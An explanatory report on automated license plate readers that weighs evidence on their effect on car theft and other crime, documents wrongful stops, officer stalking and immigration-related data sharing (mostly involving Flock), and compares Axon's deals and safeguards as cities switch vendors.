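Fixed plate readers probably reduce car theft somewhat, but there is little good evidence that they reduce other crimes. Officers have used them to track former partners, and police have stopped or jailed innocent people because of them. None of the documented cases clearly involves Axon's system. This evidence could matter in court if Axon has to defend its cameras against a general privacy claim.

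### Car theft

The best evidence comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers. They knew the month in which each of 216 police agencies switched on its first fixed camera from one company, and they compared the change in car thefts at those agencies with the change at others of similar size. This separates the effect of the cameras from national trends. Mourtgos and Adams write in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, that car theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group in the year after the cameras arrived. Other property crime didn't fall by a similar amount.

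Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, so extra patrols or a new detective unit may have caused part of the drop. The result for other property crime makes a general improvement in policing less likely, but it can't rule out an effort aimed only at car thieves. The drop was largest where car theft had been worst, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). Cameras may help most in those places, but unusually high theft rates also tend to fall on their own.

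The comparison could make the cameras look less effective than they are, because some of the comparison agencies probably had plate readers from other companies. A survey cited in the National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* found that about two-thirds of agencies with more than 100 officers had some kind of plate reader by 2016.

The cameras did less to solve thefts than to prevent them. Clearances by arrest, the cases in which police arrest a suspect, rose by about 16%, but the increase began a few months before the recorded activation dates. Police nationally cleared 8.2% of car thefts in 2023, and a 16% increase would raise that rate to about 9.5%. Stolen cars were no more likely to be recovered, though the typical recovery happened about six hours sooner.

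Flock supplied the installation records for the study. It says that it didn't pay for the research or influence the findings.

### Readers on patrol cars

The 216 agencies used fixed cameras, but Axon's early records in California probably came mostly from patrol cars. The best studies of patrol-car readers are more than ten years old, and their results are less encouraging.

*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) describes a randomized experiment with a special auto theft unit. Officers with readers checked eight times as many plates as officers who checked by hand. They also recovered more stolen vehicles and made more arrests for them. But car theft fell only after the unit checked plates by hand, which surprised the researchers. Officers checking by hand may have been more visible to thieves, though this is a guess.

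In a second experiment, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent cars with plate readers to places where thieves often stole cars, and detected no effect on theft. Plate-reading software has improved a lot since then, so a modern system such as Fleet 3 may work better. The results still suggest that Axon can't assume the 11% figure applies to its patrol-car cameras.

### Other crimes

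*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examines the use of nearly 100 fixed readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police cleared more car theft and robbery cases after the readers were installed, especially in the areas with the most readers. These gains were no longer statistically significant when Koper and Lum accounted for other differences between the cases.

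Atlantic City, New Jersey, is a better place for a test because it lies on an island, and the police put readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)*, found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes afterward, but no reduction in violent crime overall. The city had started another crime program in the same month, as Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* points out, so nobody can tell which of the two deserves the credit. (Reason Foundation is a libertarian think tank that wants police to get a warrant for most searches of plate data.)

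Its review also shows that the choice of method can change the result. A 2017 study of roadblocks with plate readers in Buffalo, New York, found that violent crime fell in a simple before-and-after comparison but rose when the researchers adjusted for the seasons.

A much larger evaluation could have settled some of this. By June 2022, 93 police agencies in 27 states had agreed to join a study of fixed readers by the National Policing Institute, a research organization. The institute lists the project as completed in June 2024 and lists no publications from it.

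### What cities and vendors report

Cities have reported conflicting results. The City of Cleveland's *Case Closure Rate Following Flock ALPR Implementation Report* (2026) describes a statistically significant rise in closed cases after the city installed Flock's cameras, even when adjusted for offense type and season. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but other changes in Cleveland at the same time, such as more detectives, could explain it.

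The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found no improvement in the Atlanta police department's clearance rates. The department cleared 9.9% of car thefts in 2021, 3.9% in 2024 and 10.2% in 2025, according to Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*. Thefts rose steeply during that period because thieves had learned to exploit a weakness in Kia cars, and this increase would have lowered the clearance rate with or without cameras. Atlanta is therefore weak evidence against plate readers, and the evidence for them from Cleveland is also weak.

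Flock itself has made much larger claims, once announcing that its readers were "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." Flock employees did the study behind that figure, and two academic researchers oversaw it. One of the researchers later questioned the employees' methods, according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

In a Flock survey of nearly 700 agencies, more than 40% said its technology had helped recover at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. But Mourtgos and Adams found no increase in the share of stolen cars recovered. Both could be true if the cameras often find cars that an owner or patrol officer would have found anyway. Police departments that have paid for the cameras also have some reason to rate them highly.

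Axon seems to have published only individual successes, such as the hit-and-run arrest that its product manager described at Stanford. These show that the system can work, but not how often it does.

### Do police need everyone's records?

Very few plate reads match a hotlist. About one image in 1,000 did in the Los Angeles police system that the State Auditor examined. EFF and the public records site MuckRock gathered figures for 2016 and 2017 from 173 agencies, and about 0.5% of their 2.5 billion scans matched.

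A camera has to read every plate to find the stolen car, so such numbers don't prove waste, as critics often claim. They are more relevant to storage, because alerts don't depend on stored reads. A system that only looked for stolen cars could delete every read that didn't match one a minute later.

Mourtgos and Adams measured the effect of the whole system, so their results don't show how much of it came from stored records. The drop in car theft could well have come mostly from alerts. None of the studies seems to measure how often police solve a case with a read more than a week or a month old, though police departments could probably work it out from their own case files.

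### Wrong alerts and wrongful stops

In 2009, San Francisco police pulled over Denise Green, a city bus driver, after a plate reader misread a 3 on her plate as a 7. Officers pointed guns at her, ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her. None of them had compared her plate with the one in the alert. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful. The stop happened years before Axon sold plate readers.

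The Institute for Justice has documented at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers after errors involving plate readers. Camera misreads caused about a third of them, according to Reason Foundation. Most of the others came from human mistakes, such as an officer entering the wrong information. Better software would therefore prevent only some of these stops.

Hawley writes in his letter to Axon that one California police department found 71% of its Flock alerts to be wrong. The share of wrong alerts can be this high even when errors are rare, because correct matches are rare too. Suppose a system raises one alert per 1,000 reads, roughly the Los Angeles match rate, and 71% of the alerts are wrong. It then raises one false alert per 1,400 reads or so. A camera that reads 5,600 plates a day would send officers about four false alerts and fewer than two correct ones, so it is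 important to check the plate before a stop.

Hawley also writes that the Los Angeles police dropped Flock after an audit showed that in two months officers had stopped 161 vehicles wrongly flagged as stolen. Other accounts give a different reason, though the audit may also have played a part. The department said it had asked Flock to reconsider contract language on how the data is used and collected, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026). Its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, told reporters it wanted more protections for that data, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026).

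Flock's cameras may not have caused all 161 stops. Axon and Motorola also provide the department with plate readers or related services, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026). These stops are the only documented set of errors that may have involved Axon's equipment, and the audit could show whether they did.

A correct read can also lead police to the wrong person. A Florida woman spent 13 days in jail and faced eight felony counts, three of them for vehicular homicide, after investigators searched Flock's network for a vehicle by its description. Prosecutors dropped the case seven months later, when police arrested somebody else. In Bow Mar, Colorado, a camera correctly recorded Chrisanna Elser's truck in town around the time of a package theft. An officer issued her a summons based on that record and declined to look at video showing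 she wasn't involved. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the department dropped the case.

The Florida case matters more for Axon than its origin suggests, because Outpost also lets police search by a vehicle's appearance.

Such mistakes may also affect some communities more than others. In *Surveillance Inequality*, Keener, Finn and Baird (2026) found that mostly Black and high-poverty neighborhoods had a disproportionate share of the plate readers in Hampton Roads, the part of Virginia that includes Norfolk. They studied where the cameras were, so their results don't show who got stopped.

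### Officers who track people they know

The Washington Post reported in summer 2026 that at least 50 police officers had been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, according to City Journal. Several had stalked wives or former girlfriends. The police chief of a small Georgia town ran his ex-girlfriend's plates about 600 times.

In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer with using Flock to look up his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times. He allegedly typed "investigation" as the reason each time. He was caught by a private citizen who looked up his own plate on a public website, not by Flock's audit tools. Prosecutors later charged a Milwaukee internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of the plate readers. The charges concerned 20 searches of his own, which he had logged as tests or training.

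Police abused databases long before they had plate readers. The Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which officers or employees lost their jobs or faced suspension for it, many of them after looking up romantic interests. State vehicle records already show a woman's registered address, and plate readers make this abuse more dangerous because a search can also show where she parked last night.

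Audit logs are less useful if officers can enter almost anything as the reason for a search. In one Missouri city, officers gave a single word as the reason for 85% of their searches, and fewer than 3% were tied to a criminal case. Many departments also don't read their logs. None of the four agencies that the California State Auditor examined in 2020 had ever audited a user's search.

Mourtgos and Adams want outside audits, like the ones the FBI has long required of police who use its databases. This seems the most useful of the proposed remedies, because a police chief is unlikely to report himself and a company that sells subscriptions to police has little reason to embarrass its customers.

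### Lawful searches of lawful trips

Some of the disputed searches broke no rule. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock to find Edward Abrams-Phillips, who had an outstanding warrant. The same search showed his trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and the deputies cited those trips to justify searching his car for drugs. In their statement, they called Michigan a "known source state for marijuana," according to *Cops Used Flock to Track a Man Across State Lines* (Koebler, 2026). They also claimed to have smelled marijuana.

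A 2026 Supreme Court decision may make it harder for police to search travel history. According to Reason Foundation, the Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they demand location data on every phone near a certain place. Justice Elena Kagan stressed in the majority opinion that police could reconstruct people's movements afterward with no real effort. The Court didn't rule on plate readers, but this reasoning should help the drivers in the Norfolk appeal.

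### Immigration enforcement and searches from other states

404 Media found that local police had searched Flock's network on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It also found that an officer in Texas had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. Those reports are a large part of why cities are leaving Flock, according to Cox. In Illinois, the secretary of state found through a sample audit in 2025 that Flock data was going to ICE agents, which violated state law.

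The best-known California figure is that outside agencies searched the San Francisco police database 1.6 million times in about seven months. The April complaint against Flock attributes all of these searches to agencies in other states, but accounts differ. If some came from other California departments, those searches may have been legal.

In either case, the 1.6 million searches, about 7,500 a day, may include many for drivers elsewhere in the country. Flock's nationwide lookup lets an officer search more than 80,000 cameras in a few clicks, and each such search can appear in the log of every connected city. Los Altos, with about 30,000 people, allegedly had more than a million outside searches, which is hard to explain unless most of them were nationwide. The San Francisco Standard, which reported on San Francisco's logs in 2025, found at least 19 searches marked as related to ICE.

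The low number of searches marked as immigration-related doesn't show how many actually concerned immigration, since an officer can enter a vaguer reason. The 1.6 million searches are still important evidence about access, because any of them could have returned a San Francisco driver's location.

Mountain View's police chief, Mike Canfield, turned off the city's Flock cameras in early February 2026 after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to search one camera's data for about three months in 2024. The agencies had access through a nationwide setting that the police said they hadn't approved. Better training for officers wouldn't have prevented this, because the fault was in how somebody had configured the system.

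Plate data can also reach federal agencies without a search by ICE. Koebler (2026) reports in *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* that the federal government has built a massive database of plate reads through a program against drug trafficking. It isn't clear whether records from Axon's cameras go into it. Axon's ban on federal accounts might not prevent that if a police department sent the records by another route.

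Hotlists could also let police use plate readers for immigration enforcement, a possibility that *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026) examines for Flock. The FBI's national database includes a file on people wanted for immigration violations. A department that loads that file could get an alert whenever a listed car passes, without an officer running a search. Axon's system can also use lists from the FBI's database, so whether a department gets these alerts would depend on which files it loads.

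### From Flock to Axon

Several cities have responded to these problems by switching companies. The table lists the main Axon deals reported so far, including one in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, where no earlier Flock contract is known.

| Place | Axon deal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fresno | 88 readers in a five-year package of about $26.6 million | Approved December 3, 2026, to replace Flock |
| Hayward | 64 readers in a five-year package of up to $2.9 million | Approved, to replace Flock |
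| Inglewood | Readers, drones and body cameras for up to $6.3 million | Council approved the purchase |
| Los Angeles | More than 1,600 patrol-car cameras in a 10-year, $235 million contract | Police commission approved it; no known council vote |
| Denver | 50 readers for one year, for $150,000 | Approved in March 2026, to replace Flock |
| Kenosha, Wisconsin | Outpost cameras | Moving from Flock |

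The packages aren't directly comparable because most include other products. Fresno's, for example, includes an AI system for answering non-emergency calls (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). LAist reports that Inglewood's council vote was unanimous. Surprise, Chandler and Pinal County in Arizona have also canceled Flock contracts, but FOX 10 Phoenix doesn't report that they bought Axon's readers instead.

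Fresno's council also voted unanimously, after residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year and raised the same objections to Axon. The cameras can't operate until the council votes on an ordinance about their use. Denver's council, by contrast, approved its contract 7 to 6 before the city's surveillance task force had written any rules, according to Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). CBS News' *Denver City Council approves contract* reports that the contract covers 50 cameras, fewer than half as many as Flock had there.

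Los Angeles would be by far the largest of these customers. On September 22 the Board of Police Commissioners approved the $235 million contract, which also covers body cameras, Tasers, cloud storage and software that drafts police reports. The contract then went to the City Council, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026). The plaintiffs count more than 1,000 Axon cameras in California. This contract alone could more than double that number, unless many of the new cameras replace Axon cameras the department already has.

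The board separately approved a free three-month trial of Axon's streetlight cameras. *Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns* (Jany, 2026) reports that the council first delayed the trial to review its privacy protections. *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the council voted 9 to 6 for a veto on October 27, one vote short of the ten needed, so the trial can go ahead.

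Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, says agencies are switching because of the company's privacy controls. Convenience probably matters too. McCray Jones points out that a department with Axon body cameras can manage everything through one company. Many of these departments already know Axon's sales staff and software, and they may find it easier to add plate readers to an existing contract than to sign with a new vendor.

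### Axon's safeguards and its ethics board

Axon's default settings would prevent some of the problems that occurred with Flock. If sharing starts only by invitation and federal accounts can't join, Mountain View's problem is less likely to recur. These controls would do little to stop an officer from using his own department's cameras to stalk a former partner, because he already has permission to search them.

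Smith told investors that Axon would address that problem by building AI tools to look for unusual search behavior. Flock already sells a similar tool, which led a Georgia department to fire five officers in summer 2026. Axon's plan is sensible but doesn't yet distinguish it from Flock. The company didn't respond when FOX 10 Phoenix asked how the tools would work.

Axon's AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board, a group of outside experts, published a report on plate readers in October 2019, long before the lawsuit and while Axon was preparing Fleet 3. The board recommended that no community adopt plate readers without an open, democratic process, that police have clear, public policies for using them, and that companies such as Axon design their systems to make that use transparent. It also found little research on whether the benefits outweighed the costs, which is still partly true.

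The drivers could cite that report as evidence that Axon knew public policies were important four years before the class period began, which might help them show that the company acted knowingly. Axon could reply that the board expected police departments to write the policies, which is also Axon's position. The board can no longer do much to restrain the company. Nine of its members resigned in June 2022, after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers.

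Hawley wrote to Axon that companies' internal policies are "in practice, the only safeguards" for Americans. That overstates the case in California, which has a plate reader law, though weak enforcement brings the claim closer to the truth. His most useful question is how accurately Axon's system identifies vehicles and how often its alerts are wrong. It isn't clear whether Axon answered by the September 16 deadline, and no answer has become public.

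### Which of these problems involved Axon?

| Problem | Documented case | Whose system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest | Florida woman jailed for 13 days | Flock |
| Wrong stolen-car stops | 161 vehicles in Los Angeles | Flock, according to Hawley; the police also used Axon and Motorola |
| Other wrongful stops | 31 cases collected by the Institute for Justice | Not specified by Reason Foundation |
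| Tracking a partner | Milwaukee officer | Flock |
| Searches for ICE | Local police in several states | Flock |
| Out-of-state access | San Francisco and Los Altos | Flock |
| Settings changed without approval | Mountain View | Flock |

Few outsiders have examined Axon's record, which looks clean compared with Flock's. Reporters uncovered much of the misuse of Flock by getting its search logs through public records requests, and have only begun to do the same with Axon. 404 Media had not published any findings from the six agencies' Axon logs by late September, and no later report has turned up.

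Axon also has far fewer cameras than Flock, so fewer cases of misuse are likely to come to light. Flock has about 120,000 cameras, and the Washington Post counted at least 50 officers in misuse cases across all plate reader networks. Even if all 50 had used Flock, that would be about 0.4 known cases per 1,000 cameras. At that rate, the roughly 1,000 Axon cameras that the plaintiffs count in California would most likely have produced no known case, even if Axon's safeguards were no better than Flock's.
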